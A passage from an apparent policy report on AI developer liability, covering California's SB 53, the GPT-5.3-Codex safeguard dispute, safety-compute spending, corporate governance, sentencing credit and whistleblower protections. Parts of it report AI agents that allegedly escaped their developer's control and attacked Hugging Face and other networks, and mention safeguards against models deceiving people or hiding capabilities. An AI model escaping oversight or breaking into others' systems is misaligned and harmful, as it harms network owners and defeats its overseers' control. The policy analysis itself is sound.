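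No official routinely checks whether developers follow their protocols. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by contrast, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for later policy by letting companies design their own practices while government bodies verify their claims. They add that California must still strengthen its system for evaluating models and decide how detailed protocols should be.

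Verification has proved difficult even for an official who can legally demand documents. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). By mid-November, the state was complaining in court that the company had handed over mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

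The lawsuit contains the most serious claim so far about whether a developer followed its own protocol. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the company with the best record in the White House study and the second-best protocol in the SaferAI study was not following its written policies. Neither study's scores could have revealed this, since both rely on what companies publish.

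### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect, and it depended on the meaning of one condition in a safety protocol. Nolan (2026) describes both sides' positions in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, the protocol OpenAI uses to classify models before release. A "high" rating means the company considers a model capable of facilitating significant cyber harm.

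For models with a high cybersecurity risk, the framework calls for special safeguards against misalignment, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. If that is true, the company violated SB 53, whether or not the model harmed anyone.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework requires the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. OpenAI based that conclusion on substitute tests, because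 it has no definitive way to measure such autonomy, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

The critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and said that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". He accused OpenAI of claiming ambiguity instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan or updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change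 it when necessary, as long as it follows the current version and is honest about it.

The critics of the wording make a reasonable point about timing. A clarification published together with a model can't guide the decision to release it, and readers can't tell whether it records the rule's original meaning or reinterprets the rule to allow the release. The dispute about autonomy is harder to settle from outside, because the company's own tests and experts supplied nearly all of the evidence.

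The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation. Ten months later, no enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public. Bonta's November lawsuit concerns the Hugging Face attack and relies on general laws. His silence on the earlier case is weak evidence either way, because his office may have accepted OpenAI's reading, may still be investigating, or may have considered a violation with no victims too minor to pursue.

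### What the dispute means for a shield

Under SB 53, at most a few million dollars depended on the disagreement. Under a shield like SB 3444's, if the model had later caused a $2 billion disaster of the kind the bill covers, the same few words could have determined whether the victims could sue for ordinary negligence or had to prove recklessness.

A court might resolve such an ambiguity in the victims' favour on either of two grounds. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a developer relying on an immunity would normally have to prove that it had met the conditions. But SB 3444 contains no rule for interpreting protocols, and a judge might hesitate to overrule a company's engineers on what their own technical document meant.

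If courts gave developers the benefit of the doubt, unclear drafting would become profitable. In the worked example, a solvent developer takes real care only if faking it carries more than a 25% chance of losing its immunity. Suppose a developer that skips a safeguard has a 50% chance of being caught. If the protocol plainly required the safeguard, faking costs the developer $21 million on average, compared with $11 million for real care. But if the wording is vague enough that a court would side with the victims only 40% of the time, the chance of losing immunity falls to 20%. Faking then costs $9 million on average, so the developer skips the safeguard.

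The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had written a fairly specific rule and announced that the model had reached the "high" category. The watchdog would have had no basis for accusing a company whose protocol promised to "consider additional safeguards as appropriate." An adherence condition therefore puts the most legal pressure on the companies that promise and disclose the most. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring protocols detailed enough for outsiders to check, as SB 1047 would have done, or by having a public body settle the meaning of unclear provisions before a release. They could also disregard any clarification a developer publishes after testing the model in question.

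### Doctors who follow clinical guidelines

Medicine has the longest experience with rewarding people for following a written standard. Clinical guidelines set out how doctors should handle a particular condition or procedure, and several American states have considered protecting doctors who follow them from malpractice claims.

In the 1990s, Maine ran a demonstration project in anaesthesiology, emergency medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, and radiology. Doctors who joined could defend themselves by showing that they had followed a state-approved guideline, while patients could not use the guidelines to prove negligence unless the doctor raised them first. Most eligible doctors signed up, but there is only one recorded instance of a defendant using the defence, and evaluators found no measurable effect on claims or insurance premiums.

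A later study of Oregon malpractice claims suggests why. In *Health Affairs* in 2014, Allen Kachalia and colleagues reviewed 266 claims from 2002 to 2009 and assessed how each would have ended if the state had protected doctors who followed guidelines. Only about 1% would have changed in the doctor's favour. The protection mattered only in the rare cases where a guideline covered the treatment, the doctor had followed it, and the patient would otherwise probably have won. They concluded that the main benefit might be safer care, if the promise of protection persuaded more doctors to follow guidelines.

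Their method could not test that hope. They applied a hypothetical rule to past cases, in which doctors had no such protection to aim for, and they looked only at injuries that had led to a claim.

The economist and lawyer Michael Frakes found better evidence that doctors respond to a legal standard. In a 2013 article in the *American Economic Review*, he studied states that stopped judging doctors by local custom and began judging them by national practice. After the change, the gap between a state's use of various treatments and the national rate shrank by 30% to 50%, whether the state had started above or below that rate. However, Frakes detected no meaningful change in patients' health as a result.

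Frakes's result supports the idea that frontier developers would adjust their conduct to fit the terms of a shield, which gives legislators a reason to worry about what those terms reward. The Maine and Oregon findings are of limited relevance here. Clinical guidelines rarely decided cases because each covers a narrow situation, but a developer's protocol applies to every release, so a shield based on it could affect nearly every claim of the kind it covers. Doctors also did not write their own guidelines, and the guidelines drew on the outcomes of many similar patients, while AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes.

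### Companies with a cybersecurity programme

State cybersecurity laws are closer to the AI proposals, because they reward companies for having a written programme that should prevent harm to outsiders. Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives a business a defence against lawsuits claiming that its lack of reasonable security led to a data breach. The business must show that it created, maintained and complied with a written programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as one published by NIST. Whether the programme is adequate depends on the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of better tools. When a framework is revised, the business has a year to conform to the new version.

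Utah passed a similar law in 2021. Connecticut's law, passed the same year, offers a smaller reward, because a qualifying business avoids punitive damages but still has to compensate the victims.

There is little evidence on whether these laws made data safer, and it would be hard to obtain. Ohio does not require businesses to register their programmes, so researchers have no list of those that adopted a framework in order to qualify. Many companies operate across state lines, which makes it harder to compare Ohio with its neighbours. Breach statistics are also misleading, because a company with better monitoring detects more intrusions and may appear less secure than one that does no monitoring.

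The Ohio law's design is more instructive than its results. Legislators tied the defence to standards that outside experts had written and regularly updated, and they required businesses to keep complying rather than pass a single check. SB 3444 does neither. An AI version of the Ohio law would need a mature standard for catastrophic risk. The industry appears far from having one, since even a company that adopted every leading practice would score only 54% in Stelling and colleagues' assessment of existing protocols.

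### Aircraft makers after Congress cut their liability

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 gave researchers a rare chance to observe accident rates after a law removed manufacturers' liability. American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and they blamed much of the decline on lawsuits over old planes. The act bars most claims against the maker of a small aircraft once the aircraft is 18 years old.

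Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used this age limit in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2012. Planes became exempt from liability law at different times depending on when they were built, so they could compare accidents and safety spending for exempt planes with those for planes still covered. Accidents became less likely once a plane was exempt, and the behaviour of its owners and pilots also suggested greater care.

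The probable explanation is that owners and pilots control much of the risk. When they or their families could sue the manufacturer after a crash, liability worked somewhat like insurance. Once they lost that protection, they had more reason to maintain the aircraft and avoid dangerous flights.

This is good evidence that cutting a producer's liability does not always increase accidents, but weak evidence on whether a shield makes the producer more careful. The manufacturers had designed and sold the exempt planes long before, so they had few precautions left to take. They also became immune because enough time had passed, not because they had followed a protocol.

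Congress limited the exemption so that people on the ground can still sue if an old plane hits them, and a manufacturer loses its protection if it knowingly misled federal regulators about a relevant defect. The exemption therefore mainly affects people who chose to fly. Their closest AI equivalent is a professional or business that uses a model and can limit the harm. A company that could not recover its losses from the developer might give an AI agent fewer permissions and watch it more closely. The owners of other networks that the agent broke into would be more like the people on the ground. They can improve their own security, but they have no say in which model the company uses or how the developer tested it.

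## Safety spending and corporate governance controls

A protocol is useful only if staff have the means and authority to carry it out. Testing a model's hacking skills for weeks takes computing power, and staff cannot delay a release if the chief executive is free to ignore them. Some researchers and legislators have therefore looked at how much a developer spends on safety and who is in charge of it. No frontier AI statute reduces a developer's liability for good safety funding or governance. Since 1991, however, federal sentencing rules have allowed smaller fines for convicted companies that had a well-run and properly funded compliance programme.

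### Proposals to reserve a share for safety

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made the best-known spending proposal in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023). They called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. This work includes testing models for dangerous tendencies and building defences against biological attacks and large-scale influence operations. A company could therefore spend the money on protecting society at large, making its own models safer, or both.

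OpenAI had made a more specific promise in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than humans. It promised the team 20% of the computing power ("compute") it had secured by then, over four years. Less than a year later it disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, the team had never received anything close to 20%. Executives had also routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

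One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. The promise was also based on the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's compute was 100 units in the first year and doubled every year after that, a team that received 20 units a year would have gone from 20% of the company's compute to 2.5% in the fourth year. A team that received 5 units a year would have gone from 5% to about 0.6%. OpenAI could have claimed to be keeping its promise in either case.

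More recent proposals would have the government set the share. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested requiring developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish. The safety minimum would start at about 5% and rise if it seemed to be working. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank IFP, proposes that the government wait until automated AI research passes certain risk thresholds, then give companies an incentive to move resources into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. Reduced liability could be such an incentive, whereas the AI Futures Project's minimums would be requirements.

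### Spending in the bills and in court

None of the main frontier AI bills treats safety spending as a ground for leniency. The four considerations in SB 1047 concerned the quality of a developer's protocol and risk management, so spending would have counted only to the extent that it improved them. SB 3444 doesn't require any level of safety spending for immunity, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose their safety budgets. The FRONTIER Act imposes more duties on companies that spend heavily on AI development.

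A court hearing a negligence claim would also focus less on a developer's total safety spending than on whether it had left out a particular precaution that was worth its cost. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. By the same reasoning, a developer that spent $500 million on safety could be negligent for skipping a $1 million test that would have exposed the danger. The $500 million would help the developer more in a dispute over punitive damages, where it could be evidence that the company had not been indifferent to the risk.

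### What counts as safety spending

Much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it easier to sell. Training a model with human feedback, for example, teaches it to refuse dangerous requests and to follow ordinary instructions, which is what customers pay for. If all such spending reduced liability, developers could get the reduction for work they would have done anyway.

The worked example shows how this could defeat a spending rule. Real care costs the developer $10 million and halves the chance of a $2 billion disaster. Suppose a law grants immunity to any developer that spends $10 million on safety, and this developer could instead spend the money on making its model more polite and reliable. That would earn back $8 million but leave the risk of disaster unchanged. Both choices qualify for immunity, but the second costs only $2 million on balance, so the developer chooses it.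 Raising the spending requirement would not change this until the developer ran out of profitable projects to label as safety.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes the strictest approach to this problem. Companies would log every computing job and classify as capabilities work anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This would prevent the relabelling in the example, but developers would get no credit for some of the most useful safety techniques.

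The AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle with any such classification, because most research is a mixture and companies understand it far better than officials do. It proposes that auditors instead check whether the research is published. A developer that used its safety allocation to improve its models would have to publish the results, and so would pay the full cost of research that also helped its competitors. The group acknowledges that developers might keep their newest code and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to the most dangerous models.

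The share of compute a developer reports spending on safety also depends on the denominator. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative breakdown, a developer uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research, 4% for detecting misuse, and 21% for serving customers (including a small part that feeds back into training), and leaves 7% idle. If all of the "other research" counts as safety work, the developer could report any of four different percentages.

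| What counts as safety | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | All compute | 4% |
| Research only | All research compute | 6% |
| Research and misuse detection | All compute | 8% |
| Research and misuse detection | Research and misuse detection compute | 11% |

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A single week's figure can mislead, because a large training run would lower the share even if the safety work didn't change. The share is also a poor measure of the company's overall safety effort because, as Anthropic pointed out, safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Safety's share of staff or spending might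 be much higher.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that overhead applied to everything the company ran, monitoring would take up one sixth of its total compute. Under a law that counted running costs, a developer could then get credit for 17% safety spending without doing any safety research. But excluding those costs would give developers no credit for a safeguard that might have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

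Outsiders can at least check compute. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. But auditors can count chips more easily than they can tell what the chips are used for. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If they mean 6% of a company's total compute, that error would exceed the 4% that goes to other research in their illustration.

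A fixed share also doesn't determine when the developer spends the money or what it gives up. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute between customers, safety research and capabilities research. If the developer takes the extra safety compute from customers, more capable models arrive on the same dates. If it takes the compute from capabilities research, they arrive later, which gives safety research more time but prolongs the risk from the models already in use. In Gan's model, using safety compute early is usually better because safety knowledge reduces every later risk. On the reading that left most of the compute until the fourth year, OpenAI's pledge would have improved safety less than the same amount spread evenly.

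### Whether more money makes companies safer

The best evidence that resources affect safety comes from other industries. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2016, Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw compared American companies' finances with their workplace injury rates. Injury rates rose with debt and after cash flow fell, and they declined when a company received unexpected cash. Nancy Rose had similarly found, in a 1990 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, that less profitable American airlines tended to have more accidents, particularly if they were small.

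Both studies suggest that companies cut safety when money is short. Supporters of reduced liability can therefore argue that a company that has just paid a huge judgment may spend less on preventing the next disaster. But the companies that Cohn and Wardlaw studied chose how to spend extra cash, and had good reason to spend some of it on safety, since their market value fell as injuries rose. A developer whose model mainly endangers strangers has less reason to do so. Neither study tested what happens when a law makes companies spend a set amount on safety.

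The largest developers are also not short of money the way an indebted factory is, but their safety teams may not get enough of the company's chips, as happened with Superalignment. Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, but no one knows what those ideas would have achieved.

In one of Gan's scenarios, spending more on safety compute early on, at the customers' expense, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Gan stresses that these figures describe a scenario built from judgements about risk and are not estimates. Gan also assumes that safety research reduces danger, so the results cannot be used as evidence that it does.

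### Named managers and signed statements

Legislators have been more willing to regulate how developers are managed than how much they spend. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to make senior staff responsible for ensuring that employees and contractors followed the safety protocol. Outside auditors would have checked each year whether those staff had real authority. SB 53, the milder law that followed, lets developers decide the details but requires them to describe the internal governance practices that ensure they carry out their safety frameworks.

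SB 1047 would also have required an annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The officer would have had to assess the critical harms the model could cause, estimate the risk that following the protocol would not prevent them, and explain which materials and tests they had relied on. Developers would have had to submit the first statement within 30 days of releasing a model.

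An officer's signed estimate of the danger affects liability even if the law does not reward it. If the officer gave a careful account of the evidence, the statement would help the developer show that it had taken reasonable care. If the officer signed without reading the test results, it would be strong evidence for the victims. Under a shield like SB 3444's, victims of a catastrophe might have to prove that the developer was reckless, and the signed estimate would do much to show what its executives knew.

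SB 1047's penalties for a false statement were weak, however. Its main civil penalty applied only to violations that caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, and the bill set no special penalty for the officer who signed. An earlier version had put the certification under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed that provision in August 2024.

Congress was much harsher about financial statements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Chief executives and finance chiefs must certify their companies' reports, and anyone who wilfully certifies a false one faces up to 20 years in prison. But prosecutors have to prove what the executive knew. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the act, although five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

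An officer's signature may do more good before anything goes wrong than after. Dean and Larsen, who want developers to report their compute use through a channel that carries real liability, expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers much more carefully if they could be punished for errors. The risk of punishment would also make an officer less willing to rely on a subordinate's assurance that all the tests went well.

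The officer still depends on information from more junior staff. Many large companies have an internal audit department for this purpose, which checks whether staff follow the company's controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks. Jonas Schuett, in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, argues that such a department could find weaknesses in a developer's risk management and give directors a more accurate picture of the danger. Schuett also warns that senior management can capture the department, and that its value depends on how well its auditors recognise bad practice. The second limit is serious because few people in the field know what good practice is.

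### What directors must oversee

Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, which include Anthropic and OpenAI, have a legal duty to oversee them. The standard for breaching this duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million over alleged kickbacks to doctors. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. The judge, William Allen, explained that directors could be liable if they had utterly failed to try to set up a system for reporting such problems to them. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006 and extended it to directors who set up a system and then consciously ignored it. In both situations, shareholders have to show bad faith, which is far harder to prove than carelessness.

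For years, shareholders almost never won these cases, but courts have become more receptive when the neglected risk was central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. In 2021, a Delaware judge allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

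This duty gives directors an incentive to create a safety committee, schedule regular reports and keep minutes, because a board with such records can usually defeat a Caremark claim. The quality of the committee's decisions matters much less to the outcome. The standard works rather like a procedural safe harbour for directors. It does not compensate outside victims, since shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company. If a rogue agent destroyed $2 billion of other people's property, the owners could not use Caremark to recover their losses.

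Caremark claims are also strongest when the company has broken the law. In 2022, a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a company whose software hackers had used to get into its customers' networks. The shareholders alleged that the board had heard nothing about cybersecurity for more than two years, but they could not point to a cybersecurity law that the company had violated. California's SB 53 may strengthen such claims against AI developers' directors, because a board that knew its company was ignoring its safety framework would now be tolerating a violation of law as well as taking a business risk.

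In the Caremark opinion, Allen also told directors to take account of the federal sentencing guidelines, which offered smaller fines to companies with good controls. Those guidelines are the closest existing model for rewarding an AI developer for how it is run.

### How the sentencing guidelines reward a compliance programme

The U.S. Sentencing Commission, the agency that writes guidelines for federal judges, added a chapter on organisations in 1991. A company convicted of a crime can get a lower fine if it had an effective compliance and ethics programme when the crime took place. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2021), the company must have exercised due diligence to prevent and detect crime and promoted a culture of ethical conduct and obedience to the law. At a minimum, this takes:

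- written standards and procedures
- a board that understands the programme and oversees it
- a senior executive with overall responsibility, and someone running the programme from day to day with adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board
- reasonable efforts to keep people with a record of misconduct out of positions of authority
- training for staff and directors
- monitoring, auditing and a confidential way to report concerns
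- incentives to comply, and discipline for those who don't
- a reasonable response to any crime the company finds, including changes to the programme

The company must also reassess its risks from time to time. A crime does not in itself prove that the programme was ineffective. Otherwise no company could qualify, because the question arises only after a conviction.

The guidelines call for "adequate" resources without specifying an amount or a percentage. A judge can therefore consider what the company's size and risks required, and the company cannot qualify just by reaching a spending target. The drawback is that a company doesn't know until sentencing whether it spent enough.

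To calculate a fine, the judge starts with a base amount, usually the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table, the company's gain from the crime, and the loss it caused deliberately or recklessly. The judge then works out a culpability score, which starts at 5. It rises if, for example, senior managers took part or the company obstructed the investigation, and it falls by 3 for an effective compliance programme. The company can earn further reductions by reporting the crime and cooperating. Each score has a minimum and a maximum multiplier, which set the range for the fine. With a base of $10 million, the ranges include the following.

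| Culpability score | Multipliers | Range for the fine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 2.0 to 4.0 | $20 million to $40 million |
| 5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | $10 million to $20 million |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $4 million to $8 million |
| 0 or less | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5 million to $2 million |

An effective programme lowers a company's score from 5 to 2, which cuts both ends of the fine range by 60%. The company still pays a fine, and it owes its victims as much as before. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, so a judge can also depart from the range. The formula leaves out environmental offences and violations of food and drug safety law, which are among the corporate crimes most like an AI disaster.

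A company usually loses the credit if its senior managers took part in the offence, condoned it or deliberately ignored it, or if the company unreasonably delayed reporting it. Since 2010, a company has been able to keep the credit despite a senior manager's involvement, but only if the head of the programme reports directly to the board, the programme found the offence before outsiders did, the company reported it promptly, and nobody running the programme was involved.

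An AI version of this rule would withhold credit for many of the decisions that matter most. A frontier developer's executives decide whether to release a model, so if the company broke the law by skipping a test before release, a senior manager would often have approved it. The credit would be more useful to a developer whose junior engineers had switched off a safeguard without permission. This distinction seems right, because the company's controls could not have been very effective if its own leaders overrode them, but it means the credit would have little influence on the people who run the company.

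### How often courts have given the credit

Federal courts have almost never granted organisations the sentencing reduction for an effective compliance programme. Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, reviewed the guidelines' first thirty years for the Sentencing Commission and found that 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since fiscal year 1992 had received the reduction. Nearly 90% of those sentenced had no compliance programme.

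The count of 11 doesn't show that the reward failed, because companies with good compliance programmes may seldom reach sentencing. They may commit fewer crimes, or prosecutors may choose not to seek a conviction. Prosecutors consider a company's programme when they decide whether to charge it, and they often settle with large companies. Most convicted companies are small businesses, which are less likely to have a compliance department. The count could equally mean that the reward works so well that the best companies never need it or that judges hardly ever believe a company has earned it.

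The figure does show that companies did not build compliance departments to collect this discount. They had more to gain from avoiding charges altogether. A state that offered AI developers a smaller penalty for good governance might see the same result, especially if the full penalty was only $1 million. A developer would care far more about using its governance to persuade the attorney general not to sue.

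### Whether compliance programmes reduce violations

Studies of companies that were never sentenced are more informative. Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers tested the guidelines' main assumption in a 2002 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. They compared large American companies' ethics programmes, including codes and training, with their records of workplace safety violations. Companies with more extensive programmes did not have fewer violations, and the researchers saw some signs that companies used the programmes for show. However, a general ethics programme may do little for factory safety even if managers take it seriously, and a company may adopt one because its safety record is poor.

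Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen asked 999 large Australian businesses how they complied with competition and consumer protection law. They reported in *Administration & Society* in 2009 that formal compliance systems made some difference to how businesses managed compliance in practice, but that managers' values and available resources mattered at least as much. Because the businesses described their own conduct, the study cannot establish how many violations the systems prevented, but it supports the guidelines' emphasis on resources and leadership over paperwork.

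In a 2010 article in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel used independent data on companies' conduct to follow American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some of these facilities had promised regulators that they would police themselves. They were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor records were less likely to keep it.

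These findings suggest that a liability shield would work poorly if it rewarded self-policing without routine checks, which SB 53 also lacks. A generous shield would attract the companies with the most to fear from lawsuits. But the result on threats is also a reason not to rely on punishment alone, since facilities that volunteered were more reliable than those under pressure.

Research on workplace diversity offers some support for putting a named person in charge of safety. In a 2006 article in the *American Sociological Review*, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly examined 708 American workplaces over three decades. They found that diversity training did the least to bring more women and Black men into management, and that employers made the broadest gains when they made particular people or committees responsible for results. The risk of an AI disaster is much harder to measure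 than diversity in management, so a safety chief could be harder to hold to account. Still, the comparison suggests that legislators should give more weight to assigned responsibility than to hours of training.

### Cosmetic compliance and the replies to it

*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, a 2003 article by the law professor Kimberly Krawiec, criticises reducing companies' liability because they have compliance programmes. Courts and regulators can see that a company has a code, a training course and a compliance office, but they cannot easily see whether these prevent wrongdoing. A company can therefore adopt all three without changing its conduct. If the law reduces its liability in return, the company has less reason to prevent harm and spends money on an office that achieves little. Krawiec adds that lawyers and compliance consultants, who help to fill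 in the details of vague legal standards, profit as these programmes spread.

Japan's nuclear industry provides an example of the danger. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that, before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the industry's formal compliance procedures coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. They still favour rewarding good governance, and suggest that liability caps could encourage AI developers to document their safety work more thoroughly. To support this, they cite interviews in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation of governance can significantly reduce a nuclear operator's exposure to liability. The interviews also fit Krawiec's theory, because they show that documentation persuades courts and insurers, but not that it makes reactors safer.

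Defenders of compliance programmes argue that a company that gets no credit for monitoring its staff may stop looking for wrongdoing, as Arlen and Kraakman showed. They also argue that the studies that find no average effect may be mixing serious programmes with sham ones, in which case the remedy is to judge programmes better. The US Justice Department now tells its prosecutors to ask whether a programme has enough resources and authority and works in practice, not just whether it is well designed. Finally, defenders say that a compliance office set up for show can become effective once it has staff who believe in its work.

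How well this last answer applies to AI depends on whether managers let those staff succeed. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a prominent leader in Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and about 25 people by the end. It published research but, according to Kahn's sources, lost most of its influence when Sutskever fell out with the chief executive. The case shows that an office can quickly lose its power while keeping its name and public mission, although it was not cosmetic compliance in Krawiec's sense, because the law had offered OpenAI nothing for creating the team.

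A court could test a developer's governance by looking for decisions in which the company sacrificed something for safety. It could ask how often safety staff had delayed a release, what happened to managers who overruled them, and how many of their requests for chips the company had granted. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving outside auditors access to compute allocation, governance records and interviews with staff, which would supply much of this evidence before a disaster. They also warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Developers would adapt to a court's tests as well, for instance by encouraging safety teams to ask only for what managers were already willing to give.

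## Whistleblower protections

Auditors who interview a developer's staff learn only what the staff are willing to say. An employee who knows that a safety test never took place may stay quiet for fear of losing a job, a career in a small industry, or shares worth millions of dollars. Whistleblower protections are meant to reduce that fear.

Whistleblower protections can play three roles. They can impose a duty on companies not to punish people who report problems. They can help the state discover that a developer broke its safety protocol, which makes every other rule about protocols easier to enforce. They can also reduce liability, so that a company with a good reporting channel pays less when something goes wrong.

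None of the main frontier AI laws and bills treats whistleblower protection as grounds for reducing liability. California and Illinois require it. SB 1047 would have too, but did not include it among its four considerations for judging reasonable care. The EU comes closest to rewarding it. The safety chapter of its code of practice lists an actively used reporting channel and a policy of not retaliating among its examples of a healthy risk culture. Since commitments under the code can affect fines, a signatory's treatment of whistleblowers could in principle change how much it is fined.

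### The OpenAI exit agreements

Much of the pressure for these rules came from a dispute at OpenAI. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. According to the San Francisco Public Press, William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team, later told a Senate committee that if you didn't sign, you "would lose all the equity you had in the company".

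OpenAI backed down within days. Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's equity and was embarrassed by it, and the company released most former employees from the promise. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the reversal to media coverage, since the law offered the employees little protection.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to confidentiality agreements that stopped them from voicing concerns. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

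Legislators have since tried to address both problems, but mostly for reports to the authorities or within the company. SB 53 bans contracts that prevent safety staff from making such reports. It doesn't give anyone the right to warn the public, which Kokotajlo wanted to keep.

### What each law protects

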